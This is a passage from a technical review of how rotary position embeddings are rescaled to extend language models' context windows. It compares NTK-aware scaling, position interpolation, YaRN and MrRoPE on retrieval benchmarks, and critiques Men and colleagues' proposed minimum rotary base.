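The comparison at 65,536 tokens unfairly favors NTK-aware scaling, which appears to reach twice as far as the others, because Lu and colleagues searched for a good scale factor for this method only. They settled on 29 for the 32,768-token window, although the window had grown only eightfold, and raised the factor to 61 for texts of 65,536 tokens. Position interpolation and YaRN kept s = 8 throughout, so beyond 32,768 tokens their slow pairs left the trained range. The zeros result from an s that is too small for the text, so they are weak evidence about the methods themselves.

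The search for a good factor is more informative. Lu and colleagues measured the perplexity of the trained NTK-aware model on two books, using different factors at test time. The second column below adds the distance at which pair 46, the fastest of the slow pairs, leaves the range it covered in Llama 2's original training:

| Factor | Pair 46 leaves its range at | 8,192 tokens | 16,384 | 32,768 | 65,536 |
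|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13,300 tokens | 7.64 | 10.36 | undefined | undefined |
| 13 | 26,700 tokens | 7.46 | 7.25 | 8.35 | undefined |
| 29 | 47,900 tokens | 7.46 | 7.24 | 6.82 | 9.11 |
| 61 | 82,400 tokens | 7.57 | 7.34 | 6.91 | 6.63 |

In every row, perplexity stays steady or falls up to roughly the calculated distance, then rises. A larger factor raises perplexity slightly on short texts but extends the distance over which it stays steady or falls.

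This would also explain a failure reported in *An Efficient Recipe for Long Context Extension via Middle-Focused Positional Encoding* (2024). Llama-2-7B with NTK-aware scaling scored zero at retrieving one line out of many from texts of 26,000 to 32,000 tokens. The paper attributes this to inherent properties of the method. However, with the standard factor of 8, pair 46 leaves its range at 18,700 tokens, so a larger factor might have prevented the failure.

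### Reliability inside the window

The models that Lu and colleagues trained further with these three methods had seen texts of up to at least 32,768 tokens. Within that length, scores still fell steadily as the texts grew, and the decline depended heavily on the type of retrieval. These are the results at 32,768 tokens:

| Task | Position interpolation | NTK-aware scaling | YaRN |
|---|---|---|---|
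| One needle in ordinary text | 99.0 | 100.0 | 81.0 |
| A few similar needles | 93.4 | 90.8 | 63.2 |
| Text made up of similar needles | 48.8 | 39.4 | 6.4 |
| The same, with long random codes | 5.8 | 8.6 | 1.2 |

Models extended with position interpolation or NTK-aware scaling miss more than half of their targets when the rest of the text resembles the needle, even though they perform almost perfectly over the whole window on an ordinary needle test. The task with random codes is hard even in short texts, but position interpolation scored 78.0 on it at 4,096 tokens, so most of the loss comes from length.

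YaRN's low scores are surprising given its good results in other studies. Its perplexity on books at 32,768 tokens was 5.93, almost the same as position interpolation's 5.95, yet its RULER average was more than 20 points lower. Lu and colleagues found a general correlation between perplexity and retrieval, but perplexity did not reflect this difference, one of the largest between their models. They acknowledge that a fixed training recipe may favour some methods. The survey *Position Encoding in Transformers* (2026) likewise warns that YaRN has to match the training recipe.

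The near tie between position interpolation and NTK-aware scaling didn't hold when Lu and colleagues repeated the experiment with Phi-2, whose original window is 2,048 tokens. At 32,768 tokens, position interpolation scored 4.78 and NTK-aware scaling scored 32.06. Position interpolation also scored only 25.51 at 2,048 tokens, where the original model scored 83.73. One billion tokens may be too little training for a model to adapt to 16-fold interpolation.

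Newer models do much better, even without further training. *MrRoPE* compares YaRN with its own method, MrRoPE-Pro, on two models from 2024. The methods use the same temperature and treat the fastest and slowest pairs alike, so they differ only in the middle pairs, where MrRoPE-Pro starts slowing the rotation more gradually. In the example head from the previous section, with s = 8, it would slow pair 32 by a factor of 1.6, compared with 3.6 under YaRN. These are the RULER averages:

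| Model and method | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, YaRN | 95.5 | 92.1 | 92.7 | 89.5 | 79.9 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, MrRoPE-Pro | 96.2 | 94.2 | 94.3 | 91.3 | 86.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, YaRN | 78.1 | 77.7 | 75.6 | 63.2 | 50.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, MrRoPE-Pro | 82.3 | 82.9 | 78.5 | 70.4 | 53.2 |

Llama 3's original window is 8,000 tokens, so its result at 128,000 comes from a 16-fold extension by rescaling alone. At 128,000 tokens, the choice of model matters more than the choice of method. The two models differ by about 30 points under either method, while the methods differ by 3 to 7 points within a model.

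On texts of 100,000 to 128,000 tokens from the benchmark Infinite-Bench, Llama 3 with YaRN found a hidden passkey in all 100 trials and a hidden number in 85. On the harder task of looking up the value for one key in a long list, it succeeded in 9 trials. MrRoPE-Pro raised this to 27, and GPT-4 succeeded in 89. The same extended model therefore has an effective context length of more than 100,000 tokens for finding a passkey, but a much shorter one for key-value lookup.

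### Competing tokens and attention entropy

Entropy measures how widely a head spreads its attention, which tends to increase as a longer text adds competing keys. If w is the weight on each token, then

entropy = −Σ w log₂ w

The entropy is 0 bits when all the weight is on one token and log₂ N bits when N tokens share it equally. Doubling the length of a text can therefore raise the maximum by one bit.

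The next table shows what this does to a match. All the other keys have the same score, and the margin is the difference between their score and that of the match. Each cell gives the match's share of the attention, followed by the entropy:

| Margin | 4,000 other keys | 32,000 other keys | 32,000 other keys, YaRN's temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.50%, 12.0 bits | 0.06%, 15.0 bits | 0.25%, 15.0 bits |
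| 8 | 43%, 7.8 bits | 9%, 14.1 bits | 79%, 4.0 bits |

With s times as many keys, the margin has to grow by ln s to keep the match's share the same. YaRN multiplies a margin Δ by (0.1 · ln s + 1)², which increases it by

Δ · (0.2 · ln s + 0.01 · (ln s)²)

This is at least ln s if Δ is at least 1 / (0.2 + 0.01 · ln s), which is 4.5 for s = 8 and 4.3 for s = 32. So YaRN's temperature fully offsets the extra keys for heads with a margin above about 4.5, almost regardless of s. Heads with a smaller margin still lose some focus, and heads with a larger one become sharper than before extension.

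The temperature helps less when the wrong keys also match well, because it increases their scores too. If a text contains 300 similar needles that each score 2 below the right one, the right one gets 2.4 percent of the weight among them. YaRN's temperature for s = 8 raises this to only 5.8 percent. That may be one reason models with perfect passkey scores fail at key-value lookup.

*Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs* describes an experiment that isolates the effect of a length-dependent temperature. The researchers trained models on texts of 4,096 tokens. They left half the coordinates unrotated and rotated every remaining pair fast enough to complete at least two turns within that length, so no individual pair could reach an unfamiliar angle in a longer text. At 16,384 tokens, adding the temperature raised the RULER score of the 1-billion-parameter model from 14.29 to 30.83 and that of the 3-billion-parameter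 model from 21.95 to 42.00. The frequencies were the same with and without the temperature, so the temperature accounts for the entire gain.

The strength of YaRN's temperature has held up reasonably well. *LeRoPE* (2026) describes testing different values for the constant 0.1 in the temperature formula on other models and choosing 0.1 again. According to *Mid-Training of Large Language Models*, the rule also transfers from the first LLaMA models to Llama 2, but YaRN still needs some tuning.

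### Does high entropy cause the errors?

Zhong and colleagues measured mean attention entropy while their models answered needle questions. Errors often occurred at the lengths and depths where entropy was high. The pattern also held among needles at different depths in texts of the same length. This is better evidence of a link than the correlation across lengths, because longer texts raise both entropy and the number of errors.

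They conclude that uncertain attention leads to retrieval errors. The uncertainty could also be a symptom of failed retrieval, since a head whose query no longer matches the right key will spread its weight more widely. Their entropy measurement is a mean, so it may mostly reflect heads that don't retrieve. Wu and colleagues found that when a model invents an answer, its retrieval heads mostly attend to the first token, which would give those heads low entropy.

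A different mechanism can raise attention entropy when a text exceeds the window of an unextended model. *Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs* reports that in Llama-3-8B, keys and queries form clusters that point in roughly opposite directions, so most of their dot products are negative. The first token has an unusually short key, so its score is near zero, which is higher than most other scores and gives it the largest share of attention. Beyond 8,000 tokens, the rotations make the clusters overlap, and some irrelevant keys get positive scores. Attention then shifts to these irrelevant tokens, and the first token's share falls towards zero. Position interpolation and YaRN limit this by keeping the slowly rotating pairs of dimensions within the range of angles seen in training.

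Zhong and colleagues also compared average attention patterns at 8,192 tokens with those of Llama 3, which handles that length without extension. The larger base and YaRN came closest to Llama 3, followed by position interpolation and then the unmodified model. However, all four Jensen–Shannon divergences again exceed the measure's maximum, and the paper gives neither a logarithm base nor a scaling factor, so at best only the order is usable. The patterns also average over all heads, and retrieval heads are too few to affect them much.

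### Rescaling compared with longer training

Rescaling extends reach more than further training does. Chen and colleagues found that training without rescaling barely extended a LLaMA model's effective window. Rescaling alone restored most of the ability of the standard RoPE models in *Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs*. At twice the training length, the 1-billion-parameter model scored 0.01 on RULER without rescaling and 35.55 with YaRN, compared with 40.24 within its original window. The 3-billion-parameter model went from 0.14 to 45.09, slightly above its score on shorter texts.

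Training matters more for reliability, especially in larger extensions of older models. Llama-2-7B with NTK-aware scaling scored 0.72 on RULER at 32,768 tokens without training and 59.42 after training on 1 billion tokens. The two models used different scale factors, so training may not account for all of the gain, but a difference this large is hard to explain without it.

The training texts also have to be long enough. Zhong and colleagues trained two versions of Llama-2-7B with the larger base on the same number of tokens, one using 4,000-token texts and the other 32,000-token texts. Training on the longer texts lowered attention entropy considerably and let the model pass many more needle tests at long distances, while training on the shorter texts hardly changed entropy. At about 64,000 tokens, entropy was mostly below 5, whereas evenly spread attention would give 16 in bits or 11 with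 natural logarithms.

Training on longer texts does not always give better results when the total number of training tokens is fixed. With 1 billion tokens, Lu and colleagues got an average needle score of 83.7 from a model trained on texts of 32,768 tokens, but only 69.1 from one trained on texts twice as long. The second model improved markedly when they doubled its training to 2 billion tokens. A model probably needs some training texts that cover the distances it will face, and enough of them to adapt.

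Models can keep improving after their scores on a simple needle test stop rising. In the Hunyuan run by Liang and colleagues, accuracy on RULER's question-answering tasks, with texts of 32,000 to 64,000 tokens, rose from 68.68 percent to a peak of 79.44 percent after 100 billion training tokens. They briefly instruction-tuned each checkpoint and counted a question as correct if any of three attempts succeeded. Early in training, the model's confidence in its answers was lowest when the needle was 30 to 80 percent of the way through a long text, and further training reduced this weakness.

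Tokui and colleagues compared rescaling the attention scores at test time (a change of temperature) with training on long texts, in small models whose frequencies didn't need to change. Training gave higher average RULER scores, by about 2.2 points in models with 128 coordinates per head, 5.8 with 256 and 9.7 with 512. Rescaling therefore did nearly as well as training in the models with the narrowest heads.

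The width of queries and keys seems to limit retrieval more than the width of values. In the same study, models trained with 512 coordinates in each query and key but 128 in each value averaged 37.78 on RULER. Models with the two widths reversed averaged 31.28, about the same as models with 128 coordinates in all three. This fits the idea that picking out the right key is harder than passing on its content. But Tokui and colleagues found that sharper attention doesn't fully explain the advantage of wider heads.

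None of these experiments compares retrieval scores head by head under different extension methods, and no published study seems to. *Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads* (2024) compares retrieval heads after fine-tuning on real and synthetic data, but not after different changes to RoPE. It is therefore unknown whether weaker retrieval heads or something else caused YaRN's poor results in the controlled study. Lu and colleagues promised to release their models, which would let other researchers run the retrieval-head detector on them.

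### Correct copying and wrong answers

A model can also fail to solve a problem in a long text even when it can recite the problem correctly. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) inserted irrelevant text between the information and the question in short mathematics, general-knowledge and programming problems. In a separate run, they asked the model to recite the original problem. With 30,000 tokens of input, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct recited 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems without error, as many as in the short version, but its accuracy in solving the problems fell by 24.2 percent.

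They then replaced the irrelevant text with spaces, and finally masked it so that the model couldn't attend to it at all. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when 30,000 masked tokens separate the information from the question:

| Task | Llama, no filler | Change | Mistral-7B, no filler | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three listed numbers | 97.0 | −50.0 | 66.0 | −34.0 |
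| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 86.1 | −19.6 | 64.5 | −15.1 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 62.8 | −21.1 | 53.8 | −11.8 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 57.3 | −50.0 | 34.8 | −7.9 |

Masking leaves exactly as many competing keys as in the short problem, so diluted attention can't explain these losses. Only the distance between the question and the information has changed, and with it the rotation angles. That distance fits within both models' context windows, but their training data probably included no texts with a large gap, which may account for part of the loss.

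In another test, Du and colleagues increased the number of keys by putting the spaces before the whole problem. The information stayed right next to the question, so RoPE gave the same angles between the two as in the short version. Accuracy still fell by up to 20 percent for Llama and 17 percent for Mistral, so the extra keys or the greater distance to the first token must be responsible. The experiments suggest at least two causes, greater distance and more tokens to attend to, although Du and colleagues treat length as a single cause.

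Larger commercial models lost less. With up to 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o lost at most 8.5 points on any task, and Gemini 2.0 improved in mathematics. Du and colleagues didn't check whether these models could recite the problems. Their results for Claude are doubtful, since the rows for two tasks are identical.

The "perfect retrieval" in the title of Du and colleagues' paper refers to reciting a passage on request, which is the kind of copying that retrieval heads do. A correct recitation doesn't prove that the model found everything it needed in a separate run, where it had to solve the problem without writing the information out first. Du and colleagues' remedy was to have the model recite the relevant information and then solve the problem in a new, short prompt. With inputs of 26,250 tokens, this raised Mistral's accuracy in mathematics from 35.5 to 66.7 percent, close to the 70.6 percent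 it achieved on the short problems without the remedy.

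## The argument that the base sets a maximum context length

In the experiments described so far, a model's reach grew when developers made its slow pairs rotate even more slowly. The usual explanation is that slower rotation keeps these pairs within the angles they covered in training. Men and colleagues argue that staying within those angles isn't enough, because each rotary base has a maximum distance over which attention can tell a matching token from an unrelated one, whatever angles the model saw in training. If they are right, further training on long texts can't make a retrieval head work beyond that distance.

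### Comparing a matching key with a random one

Men and colleagues start from the premise that attention in a language model should favour both nearby tokens and tokens whose keys resemble the query. The upper bound of Su and colleagues concerned the preference for nearby tokens. Men and colleagues ask how well RoPE preserves the preference for similar keys as the distance between query and key grows.

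Their matching key is a copy of the query plus random noise that averages zero. Their random key is independent of the query. Every coordinate has the same standard deviation σ. In a single pair, let the query have coordinates q₀ and q₁, and let the matching key be m tokens away. Leaving out the noise, which averages out, the dot product after rotation is

(q₀² + q₁²) · cos(mθ)

because the two sine terms cancel. The average of q₀² is σ² plus the square of the coordinate's mean μ₀, and the same holds for q₁. The expected contributions are therefore

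- (2σ² + μ₀² + μ₁²) · cos(mθ) for the matching key,
- (μ₀² + μ₁²) · cos(mθ) for the random key.

The means cancel in the difference, which leaves 2σ² · cos(mθ). Adding up all the pairs gives

expected advantage of the match = 2σ² · B(m), with B(m) = Σ_i cos(mθ_i)

In a head with 64 pairs, B is 64 at distance zero. It shrinks as more pairs turn far enough for their cosines to fall or become negative. Where B is below zero, a matching key scores lower on average than a random one. Men and colleagues require B to be at least zero at every distance from 0 to L, and take the smallest base that meets this condition as the minimum for a window of L tokens.

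Men and colleagues tested the premise that similar tokens get more attention by comparing token similarity with attention scores in three Llama models, using 200 book excerpts of 1,024 tokens. The rank correlation was positive in all three models and strongest in Llama-3-8B. Excerpts this short can't show whether the preference holds over long distances.

### The minimum bases

The condition has no simple algebraic solution, so Men and colleagues search for it numerically. For a head with 128 coordinates, their program works upwards through a list of bases, computes B at every whole distance in the window, and stops at the first base for which no value is negative:

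| Window | Minimum base |
|---|---|
| 2K | 16,000 |
| 4K | 27,000 |
| 8K | 84,000 |
| 16K | 310,000 |
| 32K | 640,000 |
| 128K | 7.8 million |
| 512K | 64 million |
| 1M | 510 million |

They fit these results with the curve 0.0424 · L^1.628, so doubling the window roughly triples the minimum base. The individual steps are much less regular, with the minimum rising by a factor of 1.7 from 2K to 4K and by a factor of 8 from 512K to 1M.

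This irregularity comes from the fast pairs. According to the table, a base of 10,000 fails within 2,048 tokens. At a distance of 2,000, however, the slower half of the pairs (32 to 63) adds about +7 to B, so B can be negative near that distance only if the faster half adds up to less than −7. Because the cosines of the fast pairs fluctuate from one token to the next, such dips affect a small share of distances, but a single dip is enough for a base to fail. The table therefore gives the shortest distance at which the fast pairs outweigh the slow ones, which can be far below the distance at which the slow pairs stop favoring a matching token.

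### Llama-2-7B with seven bases

Men and colleagues tested the minimum base by training Llama-2-7B on 32K-token texts with different bases, for 1,000 steps or about 4 billion tokens per run. They did the same with Baichuan2-7B, a model from their own company. Besides perplexity, they measured accuracy on Long-eval, in which the model reads many similar lines, each pairing a name with a number, and has to give the number for one name.

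Perplexity hardly differed between bases, but Long-eval accuracy was much lower for bases below the calculated minimum of 640,000. A base of 200,000 gave the best perplexity but very low accuracy. Men and colleagues conclude that the measured threshold closely matches the theory. However, the Long-eval runs used bases of 10,000, 200,000, and 900,000 or more, so any threshold between 200,000 and 900,000 would fit the results equally well.

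The conference version of their paper adds results on RULER, including a base of 600,000. The table gives scores at 32K tokens, in percent. The column for one needle averages three tasks:

| Base | One needle | Text made up of similar needles | The same, with long random codes | Average of all 13 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 7.40 |
| 10,000 | 8.0 | 7.0 | 0.0 | 14.19 |
| 200,000 | 98.0 | 32.0 | 9.0 | 61.08 |
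| 600,000 | 98.0 | 47.0 | 12.0 | 65.63 |
| 900,000 | 98.6 | 52.7 | 18.3 | 66.24 |
| 5 million | 100.0 | 66.0 | 33.0 | 67.67 |
| 1 billion | 100.0 | 69.0 | 23.0 | 65.75 |

These results don't show a break at 640,000, the supposed minimum base. With a base of 200,000, less than a third of that, the model finds a single needle almost every time. Retrieval among similar needles does improve as the base grows, but it keeps improving well beyond 640,000. Evidently, raising the base gradually makes a match easier to separate from similar candidates. This explains why Long-eval, which consists entirely of similar lines, gave a more dramatic result than the simple needle tasks. Each score comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little.

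The large gap between the bases of 10,000 and 200,000 is better evidence for Men and colleagues' argument. The model with a base of 10,000 had trained on 32K texts, so its training had covered every angle its slow pairs reach at that length. Yet its score on single needles fell from 98 percent at 4K tokens to 55 percent at 8K and 24 percent at 16K. If the needles were spread evenly through the texts, these scores correspond to a reach of roughly 4,000 to 4,500 tokens. Unseen angles can't explain this limit unless 4 billion tokens of training were too few for the model to learn the new angles. That remains possible, because the reach is close to the model's original window of 4,096 tokens.

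### A small base from the start

Developers usually increase the base when they extend a model first trained on short texts. The blog series *Transformer Upgrade Roadmap* raises the question of whether a model trained on long texts from the start would still need a larger base. Men and colleagues answer that it would, because their condition does not depend on how the model was trained.

Men and colleagues tested this by training a 2-billion-parameter model from scratch on 1 trillion tokens, with a window of 4,096 tokens and a base of only 100. The model could retrieve information only from about the last 500 tokens, so it could make little use of most of its training window. They then trained it further on 32K-token texts with larger bases. With a base of 10,000, it could retrieve information from further back, but still from far less than 32K tokens away. A base of 1 million increased that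 distance again. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 32K-token texts with a base of 10,000 could retrieve information from almost the same distance as the smaller model with that base. Men and colleagues take these results as proof that the base determines the effective context length.

The experiment shows that a very small base can ruin retrieval even at distances present throughout pretraining. It also shows that the calculated limit is not a real maximum. With a base of 100, B reaches zero at a distance of about 60 tokens, yet the model retrieved information over distances about eight times as long.

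### Two schemes without unseen angles

In another experiment, Men and colleagues compared two ways of extending Llama-2 from 4K to 32K. Both keep the slow pairs within the angles that the original model had covered, so an explanation based on unseen angles would predict success for both:

- Method 1 uses a base of 5 million for all pairs.
- Method 2 divides the original frequencies of pairs 44 to 63 by 8, and uses a base of about 206,000 for the faster pairs.

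| Measure | Method 1 | Method 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Long-eval accuracy at 15K | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Long-eval accuracy at 30K | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| Distances with negative B up to 15K | 0 | 97 |
| Distances with negative B up to 30K | 0 | 2,554 |

The paper's heading suggests that the last two rows give the number of distances where B is at least zero, but the values make sense only as counts of distances where B is below zero.

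At 30K, the result supports Men and colleagues. Neither model has unseen angles in its slow pairs, but their results differ completely, and the model that fails is the one with many negative values of B. At 15K, the result counts against a strict limit. Method 2 already violates the condition at 97 distances, but it does slightly better than Method 1. Those are fewer than one percent of distances, so most lines in the test would not fall at any of them. The share of distances with a negative B may therefore predict retrieval better than the first violation, which the table of minimum bases records.

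The two methods differ in more than B. Method 1 slows the slowest pair by a factor of about 450, compared with 8 in Method 2, so a distant match loses much less of its score under Method 1, even where B is positive under both. The comparison shows that covering the correct angles isn't sufficient, but it doesn't establish the exact condition that Men and colleagues propose.

### The case for small bases

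Liu and colleagues had reached nearly the opposite recommendation about seven months earlier. They trained Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters for 1,000 steps on texts of the original length, 4,096 tokens, using many different bases. Perplexity on longer books was worst with a base of 10,000 and improved when the base was either raised or lowered.

Liu and colleagues explain both effects by asking which pairs complete a full turn during training. The number of coordinates in such pairs is the critical dimension:

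critical dimension = 2 · ⌈(d/2) · log_b(L / 2π)⌉

The brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up. For Llama-2, the formula gives the 92 coordinates mentioned earlier. In this account, the model can interpret those 92 at any distance, but it can rely on the other 36 only at angles that occurred in training.

If a developer raises the base to b′, the new limit is the distance at which the pair just beyond the critical dimension completes one turn:

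maximum length = 2π · b′^(critical dimension / d)

For a base of 1 million, this gives about 129,000 tokens. The figure is slightly too high, since this pair had completed only 0.87 of a turn in the original training. When Liu and colleagues tested larger bases, perplexity rose sharply close to the predicted lengths. Their formula can also be solved for the smallest base that supports a chosen length. Starting from Llama-2, it gives about 192,000 for 32K tokens and 1.4 million for 128K, compared with 640,000 and 7.8 million from Men and colleagues.

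Lowering the base instead speeds up the slow pairs, so they cover more of the circle within the training window. For a window of 4,096 tokens, Liu and colleagues calculate that every pair passes through at least a quarter turn at a base of 2,608, half a turn at 1,304 and a full turn at 652. Perplexity on long texts improved faster as the base dropped past each of these values. Below 652, longer distances produce no angles that were absent from training, so their theory sets no upper limit on length. They recommend a base such as 500 for texts of unpredictable length.

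They trained two versions of Llama-2-7B on texts of 16K tokens, one with a base of 500 and the other with a base of 1 million. At 128K tokens, the model with the larger base had the better perplexity, 7.07 compared with 9.49. But the smaller base's performance degraded much more gradually, and at 1 million tokens its perplexity was 51.28, or 19.07 with an additional rescaling of attention for long inputs, compared with 4,914.81 for the larger base.

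Liu and colleagues also intervened on the 36 coordinates. When they capped the positions in these coordinates at 4,096, attention scores varied less and perplexity on long texts improved. When they deleted the coordinates and trained the model again, perplexity stayed stable beyond 20,000 tokens. This is good causal evidence that the slow pairs make perplexity worsen sharply outside the training window. But retrieval heads rely most on these pairs, so deleting them is a dubious way to extend a model that has to find things in its input.

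*Sliding Critical Band in RoPE-based Length Extrapolation* revises the idea of a fixed critical dimension, proposing that the set of dimension pairs whose rotation needs slowing changes with the ratio of the new context length to the old one.

### Perplexity without retrieval

The two accounts recommend such different bases mainly because Liu and colleagues judged models by perplexity, whereas Men and colleagues also tested retrieval. Men and colleagues use B to explain why their Llama-2-7B with a base of 500 kept low perplexity but could not retrieve. When the base is that small, a matching key loses its advantage after a short distance, so the model attends mainly to nearby text. A model that effectively uses only the last few hundred tokens can still predict ordinary words reasonably well at any context length.

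Liu and colleagues had evidence of the same problem in their own appendix. One of their tests was topic retrieval, in which a model has to name a topic from a long conversation. The scores below are for Llama-2 models trained on 16K texts and tested on inputs of up to 16K:

| Base | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 10,000 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 40,000 | 20.67 | 19.33 |
| 80,000 | 35.33 | 34.67 |
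| 120,000 | 40.00 | 40.67 |
| 1 million | 41.33 | 33.33 |

Every version they trained with a base of 500 scored zero, including those trained on 4K texts and those with rescaled attention. The small base also hurt performance on short tasks. After training on 4K texts, the 7B model scored 38.70 on MMLU with a base of 500 and 46.29 with a base of 1 million, compared with 46.78 for the original model. Liu and colleagues nonetheless describe their method's results on short tasks as comparable with the original model's. *Thus Spake Long-Context Large Language Model* (2025), a survey, concludes that small bases avoid unseen angles but limit the model to local meaning.

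The same table fits poorly with the minimum that Men and colleagues calculate. They require a base of at least 310,000 for a 16K window, but scores are already near their highest at 120,000. The critical base from Liu and colleagues, about 72,000, fits the rise between 40,000 and 120,000 much better. However, the inputs only had to fit within 16K. If most were closer to 8K, where Men and colleagues require 84,000, the data would also fit their minimum.

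So Liu and colleagues are wrong about small bases where retrieval matters, but in these experiments their formula for large bases predicts simple retrieval better than the stricter minimum does. The formula also roughly fits the RULER results, where a base of 200,000, just above the 192,000 it gives, was enough for single needles at 32K. The experiments don't test whether a base between 10,000 and 200,000 would also have been enough.

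### When a head gives its pairs unequal weight

The condition B ≥ 0 assumes that every coordinate has the same variance, which makes all 64 pairs equally important for recognising a match. Retrieval heads don't work this way, since they depend on the slow pairs and lose little when researchers zero the fast ones. The appendix of Men and colleagues contains the more general formula, before they set the variances equal:

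expected advantage of the match = Σ_i (σ²_{2i} + σ²_{2i+1}) · cos(mθ_i)

A head can learn to make some of these variances large and others close to zero. At the extreme, only the slowest pair varies from token to token. The match then keeps its advantage until that pair has turned by 90 degrees, which happens at

m = (π/2) · b^((d−2)/d)

For d = 128, this length is about 13,600 tokens with a base of 10,000 and about 640,000 tokens with a base of 500,000. The minimum base also grows much more slowly with the window than Men and colleagues calculate. A head of this kind needs a base of about 24,000 for 32K tokens and 830,000 for 1 million, while they calculate bases of 640,000 and 510 million.

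The next table compares this head with two less extreme ones. The column for all pairs treats the fluctuations of the fast pairs as averaging out to zero, so it ignores the isolated dips that determine the published minimum. The last column gives the approximate reach in the experiments of Men and colleagues. The values for 500 and 10,000 are estimates from their RULER scores for single needles:

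| Base | All pairs count equally | Slowest 16 pairs count equally | Only the slowest pair counts | Reach in the experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 80 | 150 | 500 |
| 500 | 290 | 320 | 710 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 5,700 | 4,500 | 13,600 | 4,000 |
| 500,000 | 280,000 | 270,000 | 640,000 | not tested |

Even when all pairs count equally, averaging out the fast pairs raises the limit for a base of 10,000 from under 2,048 tokens to about 5,700. Much of the published bound's strictness therefore comes from pairs that a retrieval head hardly uses.

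The calculated limits grow almost in proportion to the base, but the measured reach grows more slowly. Raising the base from 100 to 10,000 multiplies the limits by about 55 to 95 and the reach by about 8. None of the weightings reproduces all three measurements, so the base clearly influences reach, but this formula alone does not fully account for it. The comparison is also rough because the models differ in size and training.

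A real retrieval head is unlikely to depend on a single pair. If it did, any key pointing in the right direction in that plane would look like a match, so a head needs more pairs to distinguish thousands of tokens. The slowest pair also weakens well before 90 degrees. With a base of 10,000, a perfect match in that pair loses half its contribution by about 9,100 tokens. The 13,600-token figure shows what RoPE permits and doesn't predict how far a trained head will reach.

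Oka and colleagues provide some evidence about the weights that models learn. Keys tend to be longest around pair 53 or 54 in Llama-2-7B and around pair 43 in Llama-3-8B. Those pairs turn by 90 degrees at roughly 3,500 and 10,600 tokens, respectively, while the training windows are 4,096 and 8,192 tokens. Training seems to favour pairs that stay positive over most or all of the distances in the training window. However, long keys don't necessarily have high variance, because a constant offset shared by all keys makes them longer but cancels out of the difference between the scores for a match and a random key. Hong and colleagues identified dominant pairs by their contributions to attention scores, which is closer to what the formula requires. Those pairs were also mostly slow.

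### Other assumptions behind the bound

Men and colleagues model the matching key as a noisy copy of the query. In a trained head, separate matrices produce queries and keys, so the two can point in different directions before rotation. If a head learns an offset of 45 degrees in its slowest-rotating pair, a match is strongest when rotation has turned the pair by that amount. With a base of 10,000, the pair's contribution then stays positive up to about 20,400 tokens, but nearby matches are weaker. The formula for B does not account for such offsets.

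This assumption and the one about equal variances both make the bound too strict, but the requirement that B be at least zero makes it too lenient. That requirement compares a match with the average random key, while softmax weighs a match against all the other keys at once. In a long text with thousands of random keys, a match whose expected advantage is barely above zero will score lower than many of them. Even a margin of 3 leaves a match with less than 1 percent of the weight among 4,000 other keys, as the earlier calculation of attention shares showed. A head can therefore satisfy the condition and still fail to retrieve, which would explain why scores on texts full of similar needles continue to rise with bases far above the minimum.

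A usable criterion would have to require a margin. That margin depends on the lengths of the query and key vectors that a head has learned, so a table based on the rotary base alone cannot provide it.

### Models below the minimum

Three of the models that Men and colleagues list have a base below the minimum for their context window. The first Llama-7B has a base of 10,000 and a window of 2,048 tokens, for which the minimum base is 16,000. Llama-2-7B and Baichuan2-7B have the same base and a window of 4,096 tokens, for which the minimum is 27,000. When Men and colleagues trained Llama-2 further with its base unchanged at 10,000, it still found 98 percent of single needles at 4K. This suggests that the minimum is not a hard limit on how much of its window a model can use.

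Position interpolation is a clearer counterexample. It divides all distances by s, which stretches the curve of B without changing its height. Llama-2's curve becomes negative before 2,048 tokens, so with s = 8 the interpolated curve must become negative before 16,384 tokens. Lu and colleagues trained such a model, and it almost always found a single needle at 32,768 tokens. It scored much lower on texts made up of similar needles, which again suggests that a low B makes retrieval fragile but doesn't prevent it.

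Llama 3.1 has a base of 500,000, which is below the minimum of 7.8 million for its window of 128K tokens. But that minimum applies only to models that use one base for every pair, and Llama 3.1 also rescales its frequencies. Meta's released configuration divides the frequencies of pairs 35 to 63 by 8, leaves pairs 0 to 28 unchanged, and blends the original and reduced frequencies for the six pairs in between.

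Rescaling makes a large difference at 131,072 tokens. When the fast pairs average out, B is about 3 for an unscaled base of 500,000. With Llama 3.1's actual frequencies, B is about 14, nearly the same as for an unscaled base of 7.8 million. Isolated dips could still push B below zero in one of these last two cases and not the other, but Llama 3.1 roughly meets the requirement proposed by Men and colleagues. Anyone who applies their table to a model therefore has to check for rescaling first, because the base alone can be misleading by more than a factor of ten.

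### What stacked layers change

Men and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is "not very strict". It describes one attention head, but a model with many layers can pass information along in stages. A head in an early layer might copy something from a token 50 places back, and a head in a later layer might read that copy from another 50 places away, so the model can reach farther back than any single head. Men and colleagues add that the bound is still close to the real context length in their experiments.

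Relays of this kind could explain how the model with a base of 100 retrieved information across 500 tokens, since eight steps of about 60 tokens would cover the distance. But relaying is harder in the needle test because the intermediate tokens come before the question. The question can't affect which details they store, so they would have to carry many details forward. Relaying should therefore work better for the general topic of a passage than for a random number.

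The reply also weakens the original claim. If layers can extend the reach by an unknown factor, the table gives the minimum base only for a direct comparison inside one head with equally weighted pairs, not for a whole model. Models that stay within the limit then count as evidence for the theory, but models that exceed it don't count against it.

*Rotary Positional Embeddings as Phase Modulation* (2026) describes its lower bounds on the base as driven by depth, which suggests that adding layers raises the minimum. The paper therefore disagrees with Men and colleagues about whether adding layers raises or lowers the minimum. It also derives an upper bound from numerical precision, a question that Men and colleagues leave open.

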